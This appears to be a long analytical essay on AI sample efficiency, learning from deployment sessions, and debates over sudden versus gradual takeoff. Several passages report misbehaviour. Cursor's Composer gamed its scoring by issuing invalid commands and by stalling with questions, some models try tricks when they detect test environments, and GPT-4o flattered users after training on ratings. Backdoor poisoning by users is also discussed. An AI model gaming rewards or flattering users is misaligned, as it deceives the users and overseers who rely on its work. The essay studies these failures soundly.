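The result is good evidence against the claim that AI models always need many more tries than people to learn something new. In a small world with fixed rules, a trained model can now learn from less experience than a typical adult. ARC Prize warns, however, that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike real work. The model also learns only in context, so it loses what it learned when the session ends, and its ability to learn this way depends on pretraining and reinforcement learning that used vastly more data than any human tester has seen. Astra's success doesn't show that developers can now train a new skill into a model's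 weights with fewer examples, which is the improvement that would turn existing chips into an overhang.

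## What deployment experience could add

If developers could train what a model learns in each user session into its weights, every session could make the model better at its job. The forecast therefore includes deployment experience in the overhang, along with chips.

Learning from use takes six steps. The developer records sessions, judges how they went, updates the weights, merges what separate copies have learned, tests the result and serves it to users. Companies already do most of this on a small scale, and their results show where a more sample-efficient algorithm would help.

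### Recording and judging sessions

A company that owns the software its model works in can easily record how people respond to the model's output. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in model, Tab, that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject.

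In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the user has a probability p of accepting, a suggestion's expected score is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. A model that maximizes its score therefore makes a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance that the user will accept.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If they used the editor as much as before, they accepted roughly 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which helps programmers but is much less than learning a job.

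Longer tasks are harder to judge. Cursor's Composer model writes and edits code over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into scores and trains the model on them. When Cursor compared versions on live users in early 2026, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%.

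Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding a bad score. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the scoring.

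Simulated practice has the same problem, and real users may be better at exposing it. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes detect that an environment is fake and try tricks to get a better score. Jackson and colleagues note that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Users can also reward the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes and suggests that the ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The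 company had first said, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

A more sample-efficient learner would still need a reliable way to judge its results, and without one it would learn a misleading signal faster. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, Greenblatt listed the ability to tell reliably whether one has done well as a weakness of current AI separate from sample efficiency.

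### Updating the weights

Cursor updates Tab with a method called the policy gradient. For each action the model took, the training program calculates which change in the weights would make that action more likely. It multiplies the change by the action's score and averages over many actions:

∇J = average of R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, such as the state of the user's code, a is the action, R(s, a) is the score, and π(a | s) is the model's probability of taking that action in that situation. The result, ∇J, is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the average score.

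Like GRPO, this method needs actions from the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh sessions. A round for Tab took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. A round for Composer takes about five hours, including tests, and uses billions of tokens from user sessions. Jackson and colleagues say the scores are so noisy that training needs large batches even with fresh data. Older data would make training even harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

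Cursor usually learns what a user thinks of a suggested edit within an hour. The company expects agents to take on longer tasks and check in only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work.

Cursor has also faced an easy version of the forgetting problem, because it trains on one kind of work and can test for lost coding skill before each release. A model that learned from accountants, nurses and lawyers in turn would have more skills to lose. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and the plans of Oak Lab, a company he co-founded, depend on his being right.

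Developers could also retrain often instead of finding an elegant solution. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, described this approach in reply to Patel's essay. In the scenario, developers train the model further on fresh data every week and eventually every day, and a growing share of that data comes from real jobs.

### Merging what copies learn

Cursor doesn't need to merge models, because all its users work with the same one and their sessions go into one training run. In Patel's pooled workforce, each copy might update its own weights on the job, which would leave the developer with thousands of different models to combine. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel accepts that combining them may be harder than updating one user's weights but expects developers to manage it eventually.

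*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a possible method from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents do specialized jobs and a central model then learns from all of them by distillation. Kim and colleagues' student model kept 83% of the advantage of an eight-model ensemble, which is some evidence that distillation can combine models. But those eight models were all trained on the same text, whereas copies deployed in eight different jobs would have learned different things.

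Some of those lessons would conflict. One accounts office might book delivery charges to the project and another to overheads, and averaging the two rules would be wrong in both places. The merged model would have to learn which rule each office uses, or the developer would have to keep some of the learning separate.

### Testing, and hostile users

The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's automated tests before its release, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day. A developer that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, would have released about ten new versions between that Friday and Sunday.

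Testing every update thoroughly would sacrifice some of the speed that makes learning from use attractive. Patel points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume a developer finishes training a model, checks it and then releases it. He thinks monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense for a model that changes daily. He also knows of little research on keeping a model's behaviour safe while its weights keep changing.

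Users could also corrupt a shared model on purpose, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Poor sample efficiency offers some protection, because one user's sessions hardly affect an update that averages over billions of tokens. A model that could learn an office's rule from three corrections could learn a malicious one just as quickly, so a developer would have to be much more careful about which sessions it trusted.

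### Serving separate weights

Keeping each customer's learning separate would avoid many of these problems, but it can make the model expensive to run. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, explains why in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. Chips generate text for many conversations in a batch. At each step they load all the model's weights from memory once, whatever the batch size, then calculate separately for each conversation. If few conversations share the weights, the chips spend most of their time waiting for them to load.

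Loading and calculating take equal time when

B = (F / M) · (N_total / N_active)

B is the number of conversations in the batch, F is how many multiplications the chip can do per second, and M is how many weights it can load per second. N_total is the number of weights in the model, and N_active is the number it uses for each token. On most AI chips F / M is about 300. Pope took N_total / N_active to be 8 for DeepSeek-V3, and multiplying the two ratios gives a batch of 2,400. The sizes he quotes for that model, 700 billion weights in total and 37 billion active, would make N_total / N_active about 19 and the batch about 5,700.

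Below the balance point, the cost per token is roughly inversely proportional to batch size. With Pope's figure of 2,400 for the balance point, a company running 240 conversations at once on its own weights would pay about ten times as much per token as a fully loaded service. Patel estimates that serving one person alone costs at least a hundred times as much. Separate weights would therefore suit large organisations whose staff and agents keep thousands of conversations going.

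The penalty depends on how much of the model has to change. Developers can store a customer's learning in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the shared ones, so the main model can still be loaded once for many customers. A file of notes that the model reads each session also avoids the penalty. Patel doubts that notes are enough, and compares them to a saxophone class in which each student tries once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next beginner. It is not known whether an adapter could hold several months' experience of a job.

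### What old records contain

A typical record contains the user's request, often with documents attached, then the model's work, and sometimes the user's reaction.

Users' requests and documents are probably the most valuable part of deployment data. They show what people want done and include private material that never appeared on the web. The model's own work is less valuable because an older and weaker model produced it, and there is often no sign of whether it helped.

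Simple reactions contain little information, however well an algorithm uses them. An accepted or rejected suggestion provides at most one bit, so 400 million requests a day provide at most 50 megabytes of such feedback. The text a user types instead is much more informative, and so is a written correction. At about four bits per token, a fifty-word correction could hold around 260 bits. But users have had little reason to write careful corrections for a model that wouldn't retain them in the next session. If models did retain them, people would probably explain more, and new sessions would contain more information than old ones.

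Old records also cover only the work that people trusted older models to do. Patel still hired a person to edit his transcripts because models couldn't learn his preferences, so there are no records of a model doing that job for six months while he explains what he wants. A learner can't get those lessons from existing data.

Coding is the main exception. The code is in the record, tests can show whether it works, and an editor can track whether the programmer kept it. A better algorithm might also overcome the policy gradient's difficulty with old data, since people can learn from watching others' mistakes. Old coding records could therefore be very useful to an ideal learner, though the gains would come in a field where models are already strong.

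### How fast new experience could accumulate

The case for a large gain depends mostly on the flow of new experience. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a scenario in which 1,000 people in one job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would give about 333 years of experience.

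How much a model would learn from those recordings depends on its sample efficiency. If it needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, 333 years would teach it what one person learns in four months. If it needed fifty times as much, it would learn what a person learns in nearly seven years on the job. A model that learned as efficiently as a person would learn as much as someone could in more than eight forty-year careers.

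A thousand people working in parallel for four months don't get the same experience as one person working for 333 years, though. Recordings from March to June would miss the Christmas rush and wouldn't show whether a new hire worked out after a year or whether a building leaked in its third winter. Recording a thousand people in each of a thousand occupations would take a million volunteers. Forethought accepts that where skills are specific to one role, the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice does.

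Forethought's forecast also assumes that automated research has already produced AI that learns about as sample-efficiently as people. On that assumption, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

Patel predicted in August 2026 that if models learn from use, the company with the best model would attract more users and harder work, and the resulting feedback would improve its model further. Developers would also feel pressure to release their best models early. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June, according to Patel, and a rival that released its model in February would have had four extra months of use to learn from.

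He also expects customers to become less likely to switch suppliers, because switching would be like dismissing an employee who had spent months learning how the company works. Developers could therefore charge more. This prediction seems safer than the prediction that the leader will pull ahead, because it requires only a model that learns one customer's habits. The gains published so far, such as Composer's 2.28%, are too small to stop rivals from catching up with a leading developer, although a better learner would get more from the same sessions.

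### Copies that see the same cases

In December 2025 Patel himself expected diminishing returns from a huge workforce of copies. He thought the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand would learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He suspected that improvement would follow a power law in the number of copies, so that each tenfold increase would remove the same share of the remaining errors. If the exponent matched Chinchilla's exponent for text, which is only a guess, a thousand times as many copies would cut those errors about sevenfold.

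Additional copies mostly speed up learning. Suppose a problem turns up once in 100,000 jobs, a model needs three examples to learn it, and each copy does ten jobs a day. A thousand copies would take about a month to see it three times. A million copies would take less than an hour. Both workforces would learn to handle the problem, but the larger one would do so about a month sooner. Jobs with many rare and costly problems would benefit most from the extra copies.

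Extra copies don't help with local lessons, such as one supervisor's preferences. Patel describes a biologist whose work included judging from slides whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a new training run for every such small task isn't worth the trouble. A sample-efficient learner could learn the task on site, which would be a large gain even if copies didn't pool what they learned.

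### Data that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks the forecast overlooks a more basic shortage. He argues that for most jobs, data on how to do the work doesn't exist in a form a model could learn from. The web is full of commentary and advice about negotiation, for example, but it has few step-by-step records of negotiations and their results. Coding is different because a program is itself text. He compares training a model on text about other kinds of work to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, on chess commentary instead of games.

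If so, better sample efficiency won't help much with the existing stock, since a model can't learn what the data doesn't contain. Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap either, because developers can't tell whether a skill learned in simulation works in the world without trying it there. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of coding ability. He also argues that people reveal what they want by what they buy and choose, so data on whether customers like a new product doesn't exist until somebody offers it to them.

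Reed's "zero" is too strong if the model learns as well as a person. A founder raising money from investors for the first time also has no recordings of earlier attempts to study. She relies on books, advice and experience from other negotiations, and such a model could use the same sources. Without records, it would need a period of apprenticeship, but it could still learn the skill.

Reed's better point is that AI has to learn jobs in the real world, where it must wait for customers to answer and prototypes to crash. Forethought also expects AI to need real-world data for most jobs, so they disagree mainly about how long this would take. Forethought thinks months of recording would be enough, while Reed expects deployment to be slow and expensive, industry by industry. He concedes that a developer could collect the data itself, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear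 cameras, and he introduces his claims as "bombastic". Neither side has tested its position on a job outside software.

### Customers who refuse

AI developers can only learn from sessions they are allowed to use. GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on sessions with Copilot, its AI coding assistant, unless users opted out. The change covered the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but not Business and Enterprise. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, the data include prompts, code, file names and feedback, and an earlier trial with data from Microsoft employees had already raised the share of suggestions that users accepted.

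Large organisations are often stricter. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* prohibits staff from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they turn training off and get written approval first. The sessions AI developers can most easily use therefore come from individuals, while much of the specialized work happens inside organisations that keep their sessions private.

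Forethought thinks companies refuse to let developers train on their data because the data set them apart from competitors, and a model trained on the data would also serve those competitors. It expects some companies to agree if they are paid enough. An AI trained on a firm's records could create far more value across the economy than the firm could alone, so the developer could offer more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's shares. Patel expects developers to charge less to customers who allow training, and perhaps to deny their best models to those who don't.

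Forethought is more optimistic about exclusive deals, in which the developer trains a model on one company's data for that company's use alone. A simple version already exists. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory retrains openly available models on feedback from each client's own applications, and that its clients include Nvidia and the legal software company Harvey. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* advertises a similar service and claims that most businesses never use the data their AI applications generate.

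Exclusive deals stop copies in different companies from learning from one another, and that shared learning is what made Patel's forecast so dramatic. They can also bring back the cost of serving separate weights, which falls most heavily on small firms. Forethought acknowledges the slower learning and lists other obstacles, including distrust of the AI company, employees who resist training their replacements, and managers who want to keep control of their business. It still thinks competition would wear down resistance once one firm in an industry adopted the technology.

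### What would come at once, and what would wait

If a developer found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people and needed no extra compute, only a small part of the gain from deployment experience would be immediate. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain uses perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP over a lifetime. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would then be enough for about 3,300 lifetimes of learning, if the algorithm used no more compute than a brain. Outside text and code, nobody has recorded anything close to that much usable experience.

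New experience would arrive at very different speeds. The estimates in the table are rough and assume that the new method also solves forgetting.

| Kind of work | Usable old records | Time to gain useful new experience |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Many, often with results | Hours to days |
| Everyday questions and writing | Many, few with results | Days to weeks |
| Office work inside companies | Few, because of permissions | Months |
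| Work whose results take years to appear | Very few | Years |

In coding, data collection would no longer limit how fast the loop runs. If Composer needed a thousandth of the billions of tokens it now uses in each round, Cursor's users would supply that many in seconds, and testing and releasing each version would take nearly all the time. In office work, negotiating access might take longer than the learning. Where the result takes years to appear, as with a drug's side effects or a bridge's maintenance costs, even a perfect learner would have to wait for it or rely on what people had already written down.

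## Whether the advance would come suddenly

New experience would take months or years to collect, but researchers could still discover, in a single step, the algorithm that learns from it. Both sides of this debate usually accept that much better learning algorithms are possible, but they disagree about whether developers would build a long series of useful but inferior versions before the best one.

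### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has made the most detailed case for a sudden advance. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that a small group working on a new kind of AI will go from unimpressive results to superintelligence before the rest of the world can prepare. ("Foom" is forum slang for such a rapid rise.) He defines superintelligence as AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His argument has four premises.

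1. A simple and general learning algorithm exists, because the human cortex runs one.
2. Language models lack this algorithm, and neither more compute nor further training will give it to them.
3. An AI that had it could reach human level with about a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022.
4. Once such an AI does anything clearly relevant to general intelligence, only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate it from superintelligence.

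He concludes that AI would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years at most, possibly within a single training run. He expects this to happen in roughly 5 to 25 years.

His evidence for the first premise is mostly anatomical. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks the cortex is a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts out with random connections. People have only about 25,000 genes to specify the whole body, so the brain's design must be compact. The same design later handled farming, science and rocketry without modification, though nobody needed these on the African savannah.

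Other researchers interpret the same evidence differently. Beren Millidge, who proposed merging copies by distillation, has written that machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. A commenter under Byrnes's essay thought the cortex builds a predictive model much as a transformer does, and that language models mainly lack an equivalent of the older brain regions beneath it. If so, developers might reach general intelligence by adding parts to a language model, which would make a gradual advance more likely.

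Byrnes states the second premise as a belief and doesn't argue for it. His test is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. In early 2026 he stopped using the word "plateau" for language models because they keep improving, but he still expected them to remain weaker than people in some respects. He also admitted that he would not have predicted how much they could do. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a further reason for doubt, since models learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. However, playing a small game with fixed rules is very different from running a company.

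The third premise makes Byrnes's scenario dramatic. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifteenth of Greenblatt's estimate for a human lifetime. Ten H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, would finish the training in a little over three weeks. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to train such a system. He bases the one-thousandth figure on his own view of what the brain computes, and nobody has built anything that tests it.

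For the fourth premise, he argues that a language model gets good quickly by imitating people, then runs out of material to imitate. A brain-like system would have to work its way up from almost nothing, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. He argues that reaching human level is the hard part, and that a system able to do so could continue past it with more training and little new research. Developers could also give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies that merge what they learn. *AI 2027*, by comparison, estimates that the same progress would take millions of person-years of research.

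Byrnes expects superintelligence before anyone has released the new kind of AI to customers, so in his scenario progress doesn't have to wait for experience from deployment. But the scenario depends on a much stronger claim about compute than Patel makes.

### Inferior versions first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued that the advance would be gradual. He predicts that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year, because merely good AI will transform the economy before excellent AI exists. On this view, people start looking early for a very profitable method and use each part of it as they find it.

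Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go unnoticed for years, but he lists some that did, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. These are weak comparisons because nobody was spending billions of dollars looking for those inventions. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof might turn out to be short and still take many years to find.

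The search may also have failed so far because the necessary experiments were expensive. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that a training run with a human lifetime's worth of compute cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Researchers who could afford one such run a year will soon be able to afford several, so past failures are only modest evidence about the next decade.

Inferior versions might also exist without being useful. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for sudden takeoff, used the example of the first nuclear reactor. A pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only an hour before the one that could. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. A design can therefore improve gradually while what people can do with it changes suddenly.

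Greenblatt replied to Byrnes in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that developers would combine an early, weak version of a new method with language models, so that it would fit at least partly into existing trends. They would also run it on very large clusters first. He expects somebody to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to get there, so a simple method need not arrive quickly.

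Byrnes answered that imitation would get in the way of a brain-like learner. Suppose Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand. She would normally ask what he means. If a module in her brain made her repeat his words instead, she would probably learn more slowly. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from others' behaviour, and that developers would only need to find some way of using the data. I think Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because Byrnes's example rules out only one way of combining the two methods. A new learner could also use a language model as a tutor or a tool, without copying its answers.

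Another commenter supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Evolution only makes small changes that help immediately, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are twenty such parts, researchers who found a few of them would have a weaker but working AI. A reply compared AI research to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Inventors developed the engine through cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies its parts in a different order may have nothing that runs until the last one is in place. Similarly, evolution reached the brain's algorithm through a series of useful steps, but researchers may not follow the same path.

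### Naming the bottleneck

Byrnes argues that if some ingredient is an easy source of large gains, developers will use it early and something else will then hold progress back, but this can't be true of every ingredient. Anyone who expects years of gradual progress should therefore be able to name a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes could not think of such a bottleneck.

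His critics have named two. One is the innovations that researchers would still have to find, and the other is efficiency. Greenblatt expects the first impressive version to need perhaps a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and the improvement from there to take a while. A thousandfold gain would take a little over six years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and three years if they became ten times as efficient each year.

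Byrnes doubts that the rate of algorithmic progress in language models would apply to a brain-like AI. His *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. In July 2026 he added a note to his original essay saying that the popular picture of a long series of improvements is somewhat misleading. To the extent that the picture is true, he thinks the cause is language models' dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share. He also expects researchers to make the new algorithm efficient while it is still obscure, because they won't want to wait a year for a training run that a few months' work could shorten.

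The challenge therefore doesn't refute the gradual view, because inefficiency is a plausible bottleneck. But inferior versions coming first isn't enough to predict a slow advance, because those versions might all appear within months, or while the method is still worse than language models and few people are paying attention. As language models improve, a rival method has to improve more before anyone notices it, which leaves a smaller gap between the first impressive result and superintelligence.

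The amount of compute the first impressive version needs matters more than either side's general argument. Judging by AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games, Greenblatt estimates that getting from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects AI systems that match top experts to improve more slowly, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held throughout the 5.5 standard deviations he has in mind, the factor would be nearly 40,000.

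| First impressive version | Compute needed | Room to scale up to a 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 50,000-fold |
| A human lifetime, by Greenblatt's estimate | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | about 3,300-fold |
| A thousand times less efficient than the brain | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | about 3-fold |

The overhang is large only if the method is efficient when it first becomes impressive. If Byrnes is right about compute, developers could pass through the whole range of human ability on existing chips, even at Greenblatt's slower rate. But if the first version is a thousand times less efficient than the brain, it would already take up a good part of the largest clusters, and further progress would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips.

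In the same discussion, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100 chips' worth of compute would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, assuming no one had already built powerful AI and developers weren't deliberately holding back. He also considered a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress, which he equated with perhaps 400 times the effective compute. He gave about a 10% chance that this would happen before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% that it would happen before AI far surpasses people. A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency at no extra cost would count as such a jump. He said people who work on AI safety somewhat underrate jumps of this kind.

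### Several bottlenecks at once

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks progress is gradual because training a good model involves many different kinds of work. His *State of play of AI progress*, a response to *AI 2027*, argues that algorithmic progress mostly comes from messy work on data. When his team built Tülu 3, an openly available model, a small set of artificial examples of following instructions unexpectedly improved its mathematics. Developers find such improvements by trial and error, and they usually add new abilities a little at a time by training and sometimes merging many versions of a model. Modern systems also combine the model with search, code execution and memory, and Lambert expects each improvement to matter less as systems gain more of these components.

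He applied the same reasoning to continual learning. In Interconnects' *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he predicted that language model systems will certainly learn continually, but not in the way people do. He thinks developers have stopped trying to imitate human intelligence and are turning an early but working technology into a mature one as fast as they can.

Other bottlenecks can soften a jump in sample efficiency. Suppose a company needs twelve months to train an AI for one of its jobs, with eight months spent collecting examples and four on permissions, scoring and testing. An algorithm that needed a thousandth of the examples would cut the eight months to a few hours, but the project would still take four months, a third of the original time. To go faster, developers would then have to improve the other steps one by one.

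Byrnes rejects the assumption behind this calculation because he thinks a sufficiently general learner wouldn't need a development project for each job. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control without anyone redesigning their brain, and he expects future AI to work out each new task in the same way. This would remove much of the data work and probably some of the testing, but the AI would still need access to the company's records, and somebody would have to decide whether its work was good enough.

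Lambert also predicted that AI would make a lot of progress without an obvious acceleration, and the evidence since then is mostly against him. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of progress and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Developers training specifically for popular tests, which Lambert warned about, could explain some of it. Still, Lambert did not foresee this acceleration, so his argument from complexity is weak evidence against another one.

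### How often technologies jump

Counting jumps in other technologies is one way to judge how likely a jump is before looking at AI specifically. AI Impacts searched for historical cases that looked sudden and collected data on 38 trends in 21 areas, such as the speed of Atlantic crossings and the height of the tallest building. For each new record, the researchers worked out how many years early it had arrived. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, so the new record came 95 years early. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

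*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress to some measure. Nuclear weapons added about 7,000 years of progress at once to the energy released per weight of explosive. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed of crossing about 350 years ahead of the trend. The study found no jump of ten years or more in particle accelerators or telecommunications, or in image recognition from AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the current boom in AI.

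Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a clear jump of more than a century. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these shares as a loose upper limit. On average, a trend had about one clear jump of more than a century per thousand years.

The type of measure made a large difference.

| Type of measure | Example | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of a century or more |
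|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Ship size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | Books printed | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Jumps were common in features that engineers could increase whenever somebody would pay for them, such as ship size, and rare in measures of how well a product did its job. A forecast about AI capability belongs with the second group, but the table has only six such trends, and an AI's ability at a particular job might behave differently from cotton cleaning.

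*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, reports a less selective count. Its author reviewed the histories of 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a "big" discontinuity, including aviation, radar, aluminium and the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA. That is well above the 5% that others had mentioned in a discussion of AI takeoff. But the author guessed that a closer look would confirm only about a third of the 12 as large and clear, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32% of trends.

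Several of the twelve look doubtful as precedents. Critics on the forum pointed out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane changed little that people cared about at the time. The type of transistor on the list was at first slower and less reliable than the one it eventually replaced, and computing per dollar kept rising at about the old rate. The printing press is a stronger case, but one critic attributed that jump to a lack of earlier effort, since few people before Gutenberg were trying to improve how books were copied. Thousands of researchers are now trying to improve how AI learns.

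Both counts also cover whole histories, while the forecast is about one advance at a particular stage of AI. If a field has a 24% chance of a big jump at some point in a century, and the jump is equally likely to come at any time, the chance in a given decade is about 2.4%.

These rates don't apply directly to a gain in sample efficiency, because even a thousandfold gain, equal to about two and a half years of progress, falls far below the ten-year threshold. Smaller jumps are presumably more common. The 2007 advance in computer chess, equal to a bit over five years of progress, is closer in size. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018.

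### What reasoning models did

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, are the closest precedent within AI. Buterin had them in mind when he spoke of a "magic trick". OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024, but had a prototype by November 2023. Training them used existing chips and much of the existing software, and training with a more sample-efficient algorithm might do the same.

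Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Capabilities Index. When o1-preview came out, the highest score rose from roughly 130 to roughly 136. Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, so the earlier rate was about 8 points a year. Discontinuities are measured against the earlier rate, at which the six-point jump equals about nine months of progress, compared with about five months at the later rate. Even if the true jump were twice as large, it would equal about a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate.

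Gundlach and colleagues mention that reasoning training gave a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which equals about ten months of progress at recent rates. A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency would therefore represent about three times as many years of progress as the best recent breakthrough.

Reasoning models sped up AI progress more than they raised capability on any one day. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration in its three measures to them. A new kind of training starts with a small share of a developer's compute, so for a while developers can expand it much faster than they can buy chips. A first version of sample-efficient learning might have the same effect, with a modest improvement on the day of release followed by a year or two of unusually fast progress, which would make the jump hard to date afterwards.

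The transformer, one of the two changes behind most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, is another possible precedent. According to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of their study, the many small improvements that help equally at any scale contributed less than a tenth of the total. Progress in algorithms has therefore been less even than a smooth yearly rate suggests. Developers still took about a year to use the transformer for pretraining a language model and three years to build GPT-3, partly because nobody had large enough clusters. Those clusters now exist, which is the best reason to expect the gains from a similar discovery to arrive faster.

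### Steady progress that looks sudden

A technology can also change the world abruptly even if it improves gradually. Engines improved for well over a century while the number of working horses in the United States kept growing. Once tractors and lorries became cheaper than horses for most jobs, farmers and hauliers replaced most of their animals within a few decades, although engines had not suddenly improved.

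Chess shows that whether progress looks sudden can depend on how it is measured. Under the standard rating system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about one point in eleven games, and a player rated 400 points above scores about ten. A program that gained 50 points a year would take sixteen years to go from 400 points below a champion to 400 points above. Its rating would rise steadily throughout, but the answer to whether the champion could still beat it would change only once.

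The Atlantic flight of 1919 combined the two effects. The range of aeroplanes had grown step by step over sixteen years, but a plane that could fly only halfway across the ocean was no use for crossing it. The speed of crossing then jumped with a single flight.

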